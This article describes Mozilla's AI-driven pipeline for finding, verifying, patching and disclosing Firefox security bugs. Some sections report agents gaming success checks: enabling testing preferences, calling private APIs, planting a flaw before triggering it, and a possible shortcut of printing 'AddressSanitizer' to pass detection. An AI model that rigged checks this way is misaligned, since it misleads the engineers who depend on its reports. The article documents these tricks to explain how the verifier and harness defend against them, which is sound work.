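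With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The independent agents, which had to look in certain core directories, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the cooperating agents' findings were outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per bug.

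Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The independent agents found nine that the group missed, while the group found more than a hundred vulnerabilities in the core directories that the independent agents missed. Some of that difference comes from the group's larger budget. Still, it suggests that searching each location once can miss many vulnerabilities, and that Mozilla has good reason to search files again.

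Anthropic expects groups of specialized, cooperating agents to overtake independent searches eventually. The results may not carry over to Firefox, which has already been fuzzed for years. Mozilla's simpler arrangement also helps a team that is still working out its prompts. Each agent searches one file independently, so a failed search affects only that file, and engineers can read its log without reconstructing a conversation among dozens of agents.

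Those logs mattered more as the number of searches grew, because nobody could watch every search live. According to jc-aiwiki, Mozilla had a language model summarize the logs, then used those summaries, along with comments from Firefox engineers, to improve the prompts.

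## How were the models' findings confirmed?

Mozilla accepts a finding only if a test case reproduces it. If an agent convincingly explains how some code mishandles memory but can't produce a test that makes Firefox fail, the harness drops the claim and no engineer has to read it. Mozilla's engineers consider this the key feature of a harness because it lets them dismiss "unreproducible speculation".

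In March, Mozilla began holding outside researchers to the same standard. They now need a simple, reproducible test case to earn a bounty, and Mozilla gives much lower priority to reports without credible evidence of a security problem. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* also asks for either a crash record, such as an AddressSanitizer report, or an explanation of the bug's cause.

The rule probably loses some real bugs, since an agent can be right about a flaw and still fail to trigger it. Timing-dependent bugs are especially easy to miss, because a test might crash the browser once and then run a hundred times without trouble. In one published report, the agent sent the parent process thousands of certificate hashes, which took long enough to copy that the timing needed to trigger the bug became much more likely. Mozilla has not published how often its agents suspect a bug and give up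 on it. A later search may still find a missed bug, while a false report immediately takes up an engineer's time.

### What an AddressSanitizer report proves

According to *Address Sanitizer*, Mozilla's guide for Firefox developers, compiling Firefox with the tool adds a check to every read and write of memory. The tool also replaces the standard functions that request and release memory, so it can track which blocks are in use and detect an access outside them.

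LLVM, the compiler project that includes the tool, says it "does not produce false alarms". LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* lists one exception, an optional check on containers such as resizable arrays, which can raise false alarms when developers compile only part of a program with the tool. The tool stops at the first error because corrupted memory leaves a program in an inconsistent state, which could make later errors misleading.

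This gives an agent an unusually clear goal. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead says of memory corruption that "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the agent doesn't trigger it, Mozilla tells it to keep working. The checks are also fast enough to run on every attempt. According to LLVM, they typically make a program run two times slower, and Mozilla finds the difference barely noticeable in an optimized Firefox build.

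The error report also helps the engineer. For a use-after-free, it lists the chain of function calls that led to the bad access, along with the chains that allocated and freed the memory. In the XSLT bug, this should lead an engineer to both the code that used the old address and the code that had rebuilt the table. The engineer can also check the agent's explanation, which may be wrong, against the report.

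### Bugs without a clear signal

Grinstead calls the pipeline "extremely reliable" at filtering out false positives, but only where there is a clearly defined success condition. The wallpaper bug has no such condition, because nothing crashes when the parent process decodes the image. To call this a bug, someone has to decide that the parent process shouldn't have trusted the content process with that choice. That judgment, which Mozilla describes as "difficult-to-automate reasoning", depends on knowing how Firefox is supposed to divide trust between its processes.

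Other kinds of bug can have success conditions too. In its exploit experiment, Anthropic required Claude to read and write a file on the target machine, which a program can check easily. Several promises in Mozilla's bounty rules would also make good tests. For example, JavaScript from an attacker should never run in the parent process, and a content process should never be able to change certain memory that the parent shares with it. An agent that broke either promise would have found a serious flaw even if AddressSanitizer reported nothing.

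But someone has to write a separate check for each promise, while AddressSanitizer covers memory errors across nearly the whole browser. The May post doesn't say whether Mozilla wrote any such checks. So the pipeline probably favors memory-safety bugs, especially since the file ranking Grinstead described also targets them. If the pipeline found few logic errors, that would be weak evidence that Firefox has few of them.

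### Crashes that don't count

Even when AddressSanitizer correctly reports a memory error, the finding can be worthless, because the agent may have caused the error by changing the browser or its settings.

The simplest way to do this is to enable a testing preference. Firefox has settings for its developers' automated tests, and some of them expose features or behavior that ordinary users never encounter. An agent can also use a private API, meaning functions that Firefox's own code can call but a web page can't. These functions may be safe as Firefox uses them but crash when a test page calls them in another way. Grinstead told Help Net Security that changed preconditions like these caused most of the false positives his team saw. The most blatant method is to plant a flaw in the source code and then attack it.

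Mozilla could reject every finding that involved a change to Firefox, but it would lose good ones, such as the color picker bug. A more useful question is whether an attacker or an ordinary user could bring about the same conditions in a normal copy of Firefox. Mozilla doesn't state the test in these words, but it fits the cases that its engineers have described:

| What the agent does | Could it happen in normal use or a real attack? | Valid finding? |
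|---|---|---|
| Patches the color picker to select a color | Yes, a user can select one | Yes |
| Imitates a malicious DNS server | Yes, an attacker can run one | Yes |
| Changes code in the content process to attack the parent process | Yes, once an attacker controls the content process | Yes |
| Enables a preference meant for testing | Not normally | No |
| Calls a private API from a test page | No | No |
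| Adds a vulnerability and then triggers it | No | No |

Crashes that depend on particular settings are the hardest to judge. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* treats a setting as supported if users can change it on Firefox's ordinary preferences page, or if it is on by default in a current version, including the Nightly and Beta test versions. Settings that users can reach only through about:config, a page of advanced options, are usually unsupported. Mozilla may still rate a bug that depends on one as high severity internally, while paying the researcher little or nothing. A crash that requires an unusual setting may therefore expose a mistake worth fixing, and a verifier that rejected all such crashes would be too strict.

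### The verifier agent

According to Vo, Mozilla's verifier agent reviews each apparent success before an engineer sees it, checking for changes to the source code, unrealistic settings and invalid assumptions. It is unclear how many of the April findings went through this step.

A separate agent makes sense because the first one was told that a bug exists. It may well defend a result that took it many attempts to produce if it is asked to check its own work. The verifier can instead start by looking for a reason the result shouldn't count.

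However, a verifier that only reads the first agent's argument may wrongly accept it. ChatPRD's *Create an AI-Powered Patch and Verification Loop for Security Bugs*, another guide based on the interview, recommends that other teams give the verifier only the report and the source code and make it reproduce the bug independently. Mozilla hasn't said how much information its own verifier receives.

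An ordinary program could do some of this work by running the test case in a fresh AddressSanitizer build with the default settings. A crash there would show that the agent hadn't planted the flaw or relied on a special preference. This test wouldn't work for the color picker bug or for most sandbox escapes, which depend on a modified browser, so something has to read the modification and judge whether it is fair. A language model seems most useful as a verifier in these cases, though it is also most likely to be wrong in them.

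According to the documentation for *fx-audit-mcp*, which Mozilla has released, its JavaScript tool detects some crashes by looking for the word "AddressSanitizer" in the error output. A script that printed that word without crashing might therefore pass the check. There is no sign that an agent has tried this, but a verifier should catch this kind of shortcut by reading the test case.

Firefox engineers caught at least some of the cheating that got past the automated checks. Grinstead says that whenever the team sees a false positive, it updates the harness to prevent similar ones. For instance, if an engineer rejects a report because it relies on a testing preference, Mozilla can forbid that preference in later searches. Engineers then don't have to keep rejecting the same trick from hundreds of agents.

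### Fewer than 15 false positives

Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. According to Mozilla's breakdown of the April fixes, the pipeline found roughly 345 security bugs, including the 271 in Firefox 150. If all the false positives were reported alongside those bugs, fewer than one report in 24 would have been false. The real share could be lower, because Grinstead's total may cover a longer period and more findings.

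This is a remarkable change from the GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 audits, but it covers only the reports that people saw. Mozilla has not published how many candidates the harness or the verifier discarded first. Engineers could have seen the same 15 bad reports whether the agents made 500 claims or 50,000.

How often the models were right hardly matters to a Firefox engineer, because computers discarded the false reports, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to copy the system. If the models were nearly always right, another project might manage with a weaker filter. If they were usually wrong, a project without a tool like AddressSanitizer could get the same flood of bad reports that Mozilla had before.

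The figure also depends on what Mozilla counts as false. Grinstead's examples are all findings that relied on unfair conditions. Anthropic's first batch contained many findings of a different kind, genuine crashes with no security consequences. If the pipeline produced similar bugs, Mozilla may have filed them as ordinary defects without adding them to the 15.

The figure also excludes real bugs that the system wrongly rejected. A strict verifier can keep false positives low by rejecting anything unusual, and many of the best findings in the May post are very unusual. To measure how many real bugs were rejected, Mozilla would need engineers to examine a sample of rejected candidates by hand, and it has not published such a test.

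### Modifying Firefox to test the sandbox

For sandbox escapes, Mozilla lets the model change only code that runs in the sandboxed process. This rule follows from Mozilla's assumption that the attacker has taken over a content process and can run any machine code there, so Firefox's normal code no longer limits what that process sends to the parent process.

One of the published bugs involves NaN ("not a number"), a value that represents undefined results in arithmetic. A content process could send the parent process a raw NaN, which the parent would wrongly treat as the address of a JavaScript object. An attacker who controls the content process could send such a value even if Firefox's own code never would.

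The parent process must run its original code, because the test is meant to show whether that code can withstand an attack from the content process. If the model removed a check there, a crash would prove only that the check had been useful. A crash in the modified content process isn't evidence of an escape either, because the attacker already controls that process. Firefox's processes share much of their source code, so a change to a shared function could affect both processes unless the model restricts it to the content process.

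Mozilla's current bounty page doesn't discuss patching the browser, but it lets researchers make the same assumption, that an attacker already controls a content process and can send the parent process any messages. A sandbox escape found this way qualifies for the highest reward, up to $20,000.

The bounty is stricter about the result. To earn the sandbox-escape reward, a researcher has to show a way to run code with the user's full privileges, either in the parent process or directly on the computer. Reading the parent's memory isn't enough, according to the Mozilla FAQ. The DNS bug in the May post leaks some of that memory, and the wallpaper bug needs a second flaw in an image decoder, so neither seems to qualify for the top reward by itself. Mozilla still has good reason to collect such bugs internally, since an attacker could chain them with others.

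In one case, the bounty allows researchers to add a vulnerability. Firefox uses a system called RLBox to isolate some third-party libraries, so that a bug in one of them can't easily damage the rest of the process. To test this protection, a researcher may put a memory bug into the library and then try to break out. This resembles the cheating that the verifier is supposed to catch, but it is allowed because the target is the barrier around the library. The verifier therefore has to take into account what an agent is attacking when it decides whether a change is fair. One of the published reports describes a gap in that barrier, in the checks on values that Firefox copies out of the library.

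### Keeping the modified builds contained

Grinstead told Help Net Security that when agents weaken Firefox's code, Mozilla uses those changes only to produce bug reports. The changes never enter the official Firefox source code, and Mozilla publishes them only in its bug tracker.

The agents work in temporary virtual machines that hold only copies of the code and cannot publish changes. The system destroys each machine after saving its findings. Using a copy doesn't expose any secret code, because Firefox is open source and anyone can download and modify it.

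The AddressSanitizer builds would be unsuitable for users in any case. The LLVM project warns that the tool's runtime was not designed for security-sensitive use and may make a program less secure.

### A confirmed bug is not a working exploit

A test case that triggers AddressSanitizer shows that Firefox misused memory, but not that an attacker could use the error to take over the browser. An exploit has to turn the error into an ability the attacker controls, such as reading or changing memory of their choice, and then use that ability to run code.

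Mozilla says it generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether a bug is usable in a real attack. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an access outside a block of memory, the team assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Some of the published reports do describe part of an exploit. The NaN bug, for example, could let an attacker make the parent process treat data as a JavaScript object, which is a common building block for an exploit.

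Mozilla gives two reasons for this. First, an engineer might try for a week to exploit a bug and fail where a more skilled attacker could succeed, and Mozilla would have left a dangerous flaw in place. Second, the same engineers could spend that week finding and fixing more bugs.

Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.6 supports both reasons. Ben Asher and colleagues found that identifying vulnerabilities cost about a tenth as much as creating exploits for them. Nearly all of the model's exploit attempts failed, so if Mozilla had used them to decide what to fix, it would have set aside almost everything. It would have done so just before Anthropic announced a model that was much better at writing exploits.

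Mozilla is similarly cautious in its public advisories. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5731* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers a group of memory bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 149.0.2. Mozilla writes that some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption and presumes that some were exploitable "with enough effort". On April 8, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, marked the entry as having no known exploitation. Mozilla fixed the group without establishing which bugs were exploitable, so its bug totals include an unknown number that no attacker could have used.

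## How did confirmed findings become shipped fixes?

Mozilla says that finding bugs is not enough by itself, because a bug stays in Firefox until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If Mozilla had found hundreds of bugs but could still fix only 20 or 30 a month, it would mostly have built up a long list of secret, unfixed flaws. It therefore connected the harness to the process it already used for security bugs from fuzzers, staff and outside researchers.

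Mozilla's developer documentation describes the usual route from confirmed bug to shipped fix, but Mozilla has not published a step-by-step history of any one April fix. The 20-year-old XSLT bug, which Mozilla rated sec-high, can serve as an example of the route.

### Removing duplicates and filing the bug

Mozilla first compares a new finding with known bugs. Matches are likely because the agents' searches overlap, fuzzers are still running, and outside researchers have been sending many more reports.

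Mozilla doesn't explain how it makes the comparison. The crash location is an obvious but unreliable clue, since one fault can crash Firefox in several places and different faults can crash it in the same place. Two engineers may write the same patch if a duplicate gets through. If Mozilla mistakenly merges two different bugs, one may remain in the browser after the team has marked it as fixed. Running both test cases against the finished patch would catch many of these mistaken merges.

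A new finding then becomes an entry in Bugzilla. Most Firefox bugs are public, but Mozilla restricts access to security bugs. According to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, people without access can see only the bug's ID number, not its title, comments or the names of the people working on it.

Restricted access makes it harder to get a bug to the right engineer, because engineers can't volunteer to fix a bug they can't see, such as the XSLT bug. Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle*, a checklist for everyone who handles security bugs, therefore tells triagers to choose the correct component and security group, add the relevant developers to the bug, and ask them for a response.

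Triagers also check whether they can reproduce the bug. If they can't, they follow up with the reporter and may eventually close the bug. The checklist has a section called "The Pit of Despair" for bugs that engineers can't make progress on. Many of these come from crashes on users' computers, whose records show dangerous memory corruption but not how to reproduce it. The pipeline's findings should rarely end up there, because each one comes with a test case.

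Mozilla also hid some bugs that it would normally have left public, because Mythos Preview was still secret. A Mozilla engineer said on Hacker News that these would have been labeled sec-other, which covers bugs that are sensitive but are not vulnerabilities. Mozilla did not count them in its security totals.

### Severity ratings

Triagers give each security bug a severity rating, which engineers use to judge how urgent it is. Mozilla publishes the rating definitions and holds a weekly meeting to rate new bugs.

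| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| sec-critical | An immediate or ongoing danger to users | A flaw that attackers are already using, or one that is exceptionally easy to exploit |
| sec-high | A flaw that could compromise many users through normal browsing | Most memory-safety bugs; sandbox escapes |
| sec-moderate | A flaw that would be sec-high but needs unusual steps from the user, or one with more limited effects | A memory error that occurs only when the computer runs out of memory; a leak of the user's account name |
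| sec-low | A flaw with security implications but little potential for harm | A page that enters full-screen mode without the user's involvement; most ways of crashing the whole browser |

Mozilla's two highest ratings can apply to technically identical bugs. Mozilla said in its May post that it reserves sec-critical for bugs that are publicly known or that attackers are already using. A bug that Mozilla finds and keeps secret would therefore seldom qualify, which probably explains why none of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 had that rating.

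Triagers usually rate a bug sec-high from its crash symptoms, such as an AddressSanitizer report of a use-after-free, without proof that an attacker could exploit it. The published definition of sec-high refers to "exploitable vulnerabilities", which sounds as though someone has tested whether each bug can be exploited. The Mozilla engineer on Hacker News said that the team looks at each bug briefly to sort it, but "if there's any real question, we assume the worst and move on". The engineer added that the 271 bugs were "absolutely not" all exploitable, but that Mozilla had applied the same standard for years.

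Some circumstances lower the rating. Mozilla normally limits a bug to sec-moderate if it depends on an unreliable race condition, meaning a crash that occurs only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The limit doesn't apply if an attacker can keep trying. Other cases need more judgment, such as the color picker bug, which requires the user to choose a color. Triagers have to decide whether that is an unusual thing to ask of someone visiting a web page.

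A sec-high or sec-critical bug gets top priority by default, so engineers should fix it in the current release. The checklist sets a target of two weeks for sec-critical bugs and no more than six weeks for sec-high. The assigned engineer has three days to comment with a rough date for a patch, even if other bugs have to come first. Mozilla also fixes bugs of moderate and low severity, which made up about a third of the 271, partly because they can weaken Firefox's other defenses.

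### The patching agent

The pipeline also drafts patches. Grinstead told TechCrunch in May (*How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity*) that the team asked AI to write a patch for each bug but usually couldn't use the code directly, so an engineer used it as a model for the real fix. Grinstead said the team had not found this work "to be automatable", and that every bug in the May post took "one engineer writing a patch and one engineer reviewing it".

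In the June interview, Vo said that a patching agent drafts a fix after the verifier agent accepts a finding. The harness then applies the patch, rebuilds Firefox and reruns the original test case. A crash means the patch failed, while no crash is some evidence that it fixed that particular bug.

A patch for the XSLT bug could pass the test and still be a bad fix. An agent could stop the crash by blocking overlapping calls to the lookup function, which might break web pages that rely on them. Or it could fix only the function that the test exercises and miss another that kept an old address in the same way. With a race condition, the test might pass only because the timing was different.

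ChatPRD's guide recommends that other teams also run close variations of the test, along with the existing tests for that part of the program. This would catch more bad patches, but someone still has to think of the right variations.

Grinstead described a case in which the agent proposed a correct fix for one place where Firefox failed to validate something properly. An experienced engineer recognized the same problem in several related places and turned the patch into a broader design change. If Mozilla had accepted the agent's version, the test would have passed and the team could have closed the bug with the other faults still in Firefox. The published patch might also have helped an attacker find those faults by showing what kind of mistake to look for.

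This doesn't seem to have been an isolated case, since jc-aiwiki's notes on the interview mention reviewers routinely asking for the same check in other places. The agent's focus is narrow partly because its task is to stop one crash. Mozilla's engineers have a broader task. Once they know the cause of a bug, the checklist requires them to look for similar patterns elsewhere and to ask why the mistake happened. The original programmer may have overlooked something, or a function may be so easy to misuse that it needs a new design. Sometimes the code was correct until someone changed another part of Firefox.

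Mozilla has evidence that such design changes can work. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox through prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes a template that many JavaScript objects share. Mozilla froze these templates by default in the parent process instead of repairing each case separately. The harness logs from the AI searches record many attempts at this kind of escape, and Mozilla reports that the change stopped them.

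The difficulty of finding a bug is also a poor guide to how much work the fix will take. Grinstead described the RLBox bug as complicated to find but fixable in one line. But an engineer still has to understand the code well enough to know that the one line is sufficient.

People reviewed every patch before it went into Firefox, including those that began as AI drafts. In June, Grinstead still thought Mozilla was far from having a "magic button" that produced ready-to-use patches.

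### The people who did the work

AI had made finding bugs much faster, but Mozilla still needed engineers to write and review the 423 fixes it shipped in April. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla says others worked on the pipeline, triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Its engineers describe "a lot of work and long days" over several months, but have not published the total hours or the cost. The number of contributors is hard to interpret, because some may have written one patch while others spent most of the spring on the project.

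Mozilla ran the effort as an incident response, as it had in February. According to jc-aiwiki, about 100 people joined a shared Slack channel, and the pipeline sometimes turned up many new bugs at once, such as 60. The team would then bring in the engineers responsible for the affected parts of Firefox.

An engineer who knows the JavaScript engine may need days to learn enough about XSLT to change it safely. Mozilla fixed several sec-high bugs involving XSLT, so a search that found many bugs in one old component could create a lot of work for the few engineers who know it.

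Other work presumably had to wait. In the April announcement, as quoted by Willison, Bobby Holley warned that other teams might need to "reprioritize everything else". Mozilla has not said which Firefox projects, if any, it delayed.

### Adding a fix to public code

Firefox's source code is public, so a patch is visible as soon as an engineer adds it to the main codebase, which Mozilla calls landing it. Most users don't get the patch until a later release. In the meantime, an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch and attack people who still have the old version. Mozilla's checklist mentions documented and suspected cases of outsiders watching Firefox changes for this purpose.

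Engineers therefore try not to draw attention to security patches. Mozilla tells them to leave words such as "security" and "use-after-free" out of the public description. It also tells them to test patches on their own computers where possible, because anyone can view the results from Mozilla's shared test servers. If they have to use those servers, they can combine the fix with unrelated work or present it as something else, such as a performance improvement.

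Leaving explanatory comments out of security patches makes the code harder for other people to understand. One reader on Hacker News looked at a four-week-old security patch and asked whether it would ever get comments. The old code had not looked obviously wrong, and the purpose of the new lines was unclear. Mozilla's engineers put the full explanation in the restricted bug report, which should eventually become public.

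AI has made disguising a patch less useful. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* warns that AI tools can automatically analyze most fixes, find the original flaw and often work out how to trigger it. Mozilla now considers shipping fixes quickly its main protection. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an October test in which a freely available model turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks on versions that didn't yet have them.

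As a result, Mozilla has relaxed its rules for landing patches. Engineers used to need special approval for most sec-high patches. They now need it only when a content process, which runs web pages, can trigger a flaw in the parent process. The XSLT bug would no longer need approval, because it affects the content process. The NaN bug still would, because a hijacked content process could use it to attack the parent. Mozilla doesn't date the change, so engineers may have landed the April fixes under the stricter rules.

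For patches that still need approval, the engineer has to say how easily someone could deduce the flaw from the patch, which older versions have the flaw, and how likely the fix is to break something. The reviewers usually answer "land whenever", which lets the patch land immediately, but they can hold it until shortly before a release so that attackers have less time to study it. They can also ask the engineer to land the test later or to combine the patch with another change.

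### Testing, release and disclosure

According to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, a patch passes through three main versions of Firefox. Nightly, the earliest test version, comes out every 12 hours with the latest changes from the main codebase. The patch then moves to Beta and finally to the release that most people use. Engineers can copy an urgent fix directly into Beta or a released version, which is faster but gives them less opportunity to notice problems.

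After a fix lands, Mozilla gives its testers access to the restricted bug. The checklist recommends "fresh eyes" because the engineer who wrote the patch may have made a wrong assumption and then tested the patch under the same assumption. A failed fix is especially dangerous for a security bug because Mozilla is about to make the bug public.

Testing is also important when engineers copy a patch into an older version, which may lack changes the patch depends on. Mozilla supports each Extended Support Release for about a year, mainly with security fixes. Every sec-high bug is automatically a candidate for a fix in these versions. The XSLT bug was so old that it was probably in all of them.

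Staff begin preparing the public advisory the week before a release by running a script that looks for bugs that might need an entry, according to Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle/Security Advisories*. A flaw needs a CVE and an advisory only if it was in a version that Mozilla had already released, so a recent mistake that reached only Nightly or Beta needs neither. In April, Mozilla grouped many of its internal findings under rollup CVEs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself.

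Mozilla keeps the full report private for longer, usually for six months and a couple of releases. On that schedule, reports of bugs fixed in Firefox 150 would have become public in about October, but Mozilla published its 12 examples in early May.

Engineers may also keep a test case out of the public code until at least four weeks after the release. They used to do this with every security fix, but Mozilla now thinks that, because of AI, the delay is often not worth the trouble. The current advice is to delay a test if the flaw is unusually hard to identify from the patch or to trigger. The legend bug seems like a good candidate for a delay, since an agent with access to the source code needed 14 attempts.

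One participant in the Hacker News discussion saw little point in hiding tests, because a model such as Opus could probably recreate one from the patch. A Mozilla engineer replied that good security researchers had always been able to do this. Hiding a test is useful if recreating it takes long enough for Mozilla to ship the fix and users to update. The engineer accepted that AI might change this calculation and that Mozilla might need to reconsider how long it hides bugs.

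### Faster releases since September

Mozilla has also started releasing Firefox more often. In April, it scheduled a major release every four weeks and one dot release, a smaller update, in between. It shipped the pipeline's fixes in one major release, Firefox 150, and three dot releases, 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2.

The first change came the day before the May post, when Meehan (2026) told developers in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla would schedule an opportunity for a dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions. Some ready fixes had been waiting weeks to ship, and Mozilla was already making more unplanned releases than it wanted. Release managers could skip a week, and they kept the same standards for adding a patch to an existing version.

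Mozilla then halved the time between major releases to two weeks. Mozilla regarded the new cycle as an experiment, according to Brinkmann (2026) in *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September*. The cycle began with Firefox 155, released on September 1, two weeks earlier than originally planned.

Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) says the faster release cycle is meant to get fixes and finished features to users sooner and to make releases more predictable. Firefox 152 had needed as many as six dot releases. The faster cycle makes more work for the volunteers who answer users' questions, which typically rise by 30% in the ten days after a release. Mozilla acknowledged that shorter breaks between releases could lead to burnout.

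Mozilla has not said that its AI findings led to the new two-week release cycle. Neither Meehan's notice nor Mozilla's explanation of the cycle mentions bugs found by AI. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that the faster cycle gets security fixes to users sooner and that Mozilla still uses AI to find bugs, but they did not say that one caused the other. A connection is plausible, since hundreds of extra fixes would be a reason to release more often, and Mozilla's approval rules cite AI as a reason to ship security fixes quickly.

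## What did the pipeline find, and what do the published counts mean?

Mozilla's best-known number, 271, is the number of bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them sec-high, its usual rating for flaws that an attacker could trigger through normal browsing. It rated another 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low. The larger number, 423, is the total of all security bugs that Mozilla fixed in its April releases, however they were found.

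| Source of the bug | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla says only that the 111 bugs split roughly into thirds, so the three estimates of 37 assume an equal split. By these estimates, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs (73%), and the pipeline as a whole found about 345 (82%).

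That leaves about 78 bugs that the pipeline didn't find, which is a lot for Firefox. The 41 outside reports alone would have made April unusually busy by 2025 standards.

Firefox 150.0.2 also contained fixes from the pipeline, but Mozilla released it on May 7 (Mozilla, 2026), so those fixes presumably aren't in the April total.

### Why 271 bugs produced so few CVEs

When Firefox 150 came out on April 21, people who looked for the 271 bugs in the public record couldn't find them. In the release's security advisory, Mozilla (2026) credited only three CVEs to researchers using Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor or didn't qualify for a CVE. A harsher blog post, flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, pointed out that 271 was more than 90 times the number in the advisory, whereas in February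 Mozilla's announcement and its advisory had both put Anthropic's finds at 22.

The mismatch comes from how Mozilla assigned CVEs. Under a rule older than the Mythos work, Mozilla gave each security bug reported by an outsider its own CVE, but grouped the memory-corruption bugs that its own staff found into rollup CVEs. Anthropic's researchers found the February bugs and sent them to Mozilla, so each bug got its own CVE credited to them. By April, Mozilla's staff were running the model themselves, so its findings counted as internal.

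Firefox 150 had three rollups:

| Rollup CVE | Bugs | Firefox versions listed as affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | 149 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | 149 and ESR 140 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | 149, ESR 140 and ESR 115 |
| Total | 316 | |

The rollups differ in which Extended Support Releases (ESRs) they cover, so they give a rough idea of the bugs' ages. At least 162 of the 316 bugs were also in ESR 140, and 55 of those went back to ESR 115, which dates from 2023. The other 154 may be newer, or Mozilla may have chosen to fix some of them only in the current version.

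The total of 316 is 45 more than the 271 Mozilla announced. Mozilla says its security team also looks for bugs with fuzzers, manual inspection and other models, and that those findings go into the same rollups.

The three CVEs credited to Anthropic are separate from the 271. Anthropic's researchers had reported these bugs to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gave each one its own CVE, as it does for any outside report. One was a use-after-free in the code that handles the contents of web pages, which Mozilla rated high. The other two were moderate flaws in WebAssembly, a code format that lets web pages run demanding programs quickly. All three are probably among April's 41 outside reports, since the Firefox 150 advisory lists them among 38 entries for single bugs from people other than Mozilla's fuzzing team.

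The blog post had rejected the rollups as an explanation because their credits name Mozilla engineers and the fuzzing team but nobody from Anthropic. However, the credits record who reported a bug, so bugs that Mozilla's engineers found with Anthropic's model would still be credited to those engineers. All three rollups name Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler, who later described the pipeline in the May post.

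Two-thirds of the 271 bugs were rated sec-high, so SecurityWeek's guess about severity was mostly wrong, though it was reasonable in April, before Mozilla had published the ratings. A small number of CVEs is therefore weak evidence of how many bugs Mozilla fixed or how serious they were.

Some of the criticism still holds. In its April announcement, Mozilla called all 271 bugs "vulnerabilities", which many readers take to mean flaws an attacker could definitely use. Mozilla hadn't tested most of them for that. flyingpenguin suggested that the number might count code defects with security potential, which fairly describes Mozilla's standard. flyingpenguin also asked whether one mistake repeated across several files might count several times. Mozilla hasn't explained how it counts such cases, and nobody outside could check in April because most of the reports were private.

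### One advisory per bug

Mozilla kept using rollups through the summer. For Firefox 154, released on August 18, Mozilla (2026) issued four under the broader title "Internally found bugs", which covered other security defects as well as memory corruption. In *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on October 13, Mozilla announced that each memory-safety bug found internally would get its own advisory instead of being grouped in a rollup.

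Braun and Kerschbaumer say Mozilla switched in anticipation of a possible change to the rules for numbering CVEs. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), already recommend but don't require separate CVEs for flaws that developers can fix independently. They also give companies considerable freedom to decide whether to disclose flaws they find themselves. According to Mozilla, some browser makers assign no CVEs to such flaws. A low CVE count may therefore mean that a browser has few bugs or that its maker publishes less about them.

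The switch also makes it misleading to compare new Firefox releases with earlier ones by CVE count. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 CVEs: 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low. The Firefox 150 advisory has only 43 entries, but they cover at least 356 bugs, 316 in the rollups and 40 listed separately. Firefox 159 therefore fixed about half as many bugs as Firefox 150, despite having almost four times as many CVEs.

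The new advisories make individual bugs easier to count but give less detail about who found them. The Firefox 158 advisory credits many internal findings to "Mozilla", whereas the earlier rollups named engineers. Neither format shows whether a model, a fuzzer or a person reading the code found a particular bug.

### What the monthly chart measures

Mozilla's May post charts Firefox security fixes by month. The number stays around 20 to 30 throughout 2025, rises to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then jumps to 423 in April. At the 2025 rate, the total for that year would be roughly 240 to 360, so Mozilla fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

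Mozilla didn't create the jump by changing its definitions. The chart counts individual bugs, so the rollups don't distort it, and Mozilla had applied the same severity standards for years. The February figure includes most of the 22 bugs that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, so the rise began before Mythos Preview contributed to it.

The chart shows when Mozilla shipped the fixes, which may be weeks after it found the bugs. Major releases were four weeks apart that spring, and all the fixes in a release share its date. If Mozilla had released Firefox 150 ten days later, most of April's fixes would have appeared in May. The height of the April bar partly reflects the release schedule, so the total for the spring is more informative than any single month's count.

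The chart also can't show how many bugs remain. Fixes can rise because the code has become worse or because Mozilla has become better at searching it, and here the cause is clearly mostly better searching. A fall could mean that the bugs were running out or that Mozilla had spent less on searching.

One way to estimate how many bugs remain is to compare two independent searches of the same code. Suppose the first search finds 100 bugs and the second finds 50, 25 of which the first had also found. Since the first search found half of the bugs in the second set, it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total near 200. If the overlap were 45, the estimated total would be about 111, with very few left to find. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. For software, the estimate is usually too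 low because both searches tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

Mozilla could try this with its own data, since it already checks new findings for duplicates, but it hasn't published how often the pipeline, fuzzers and outside researchers find the same bugs.

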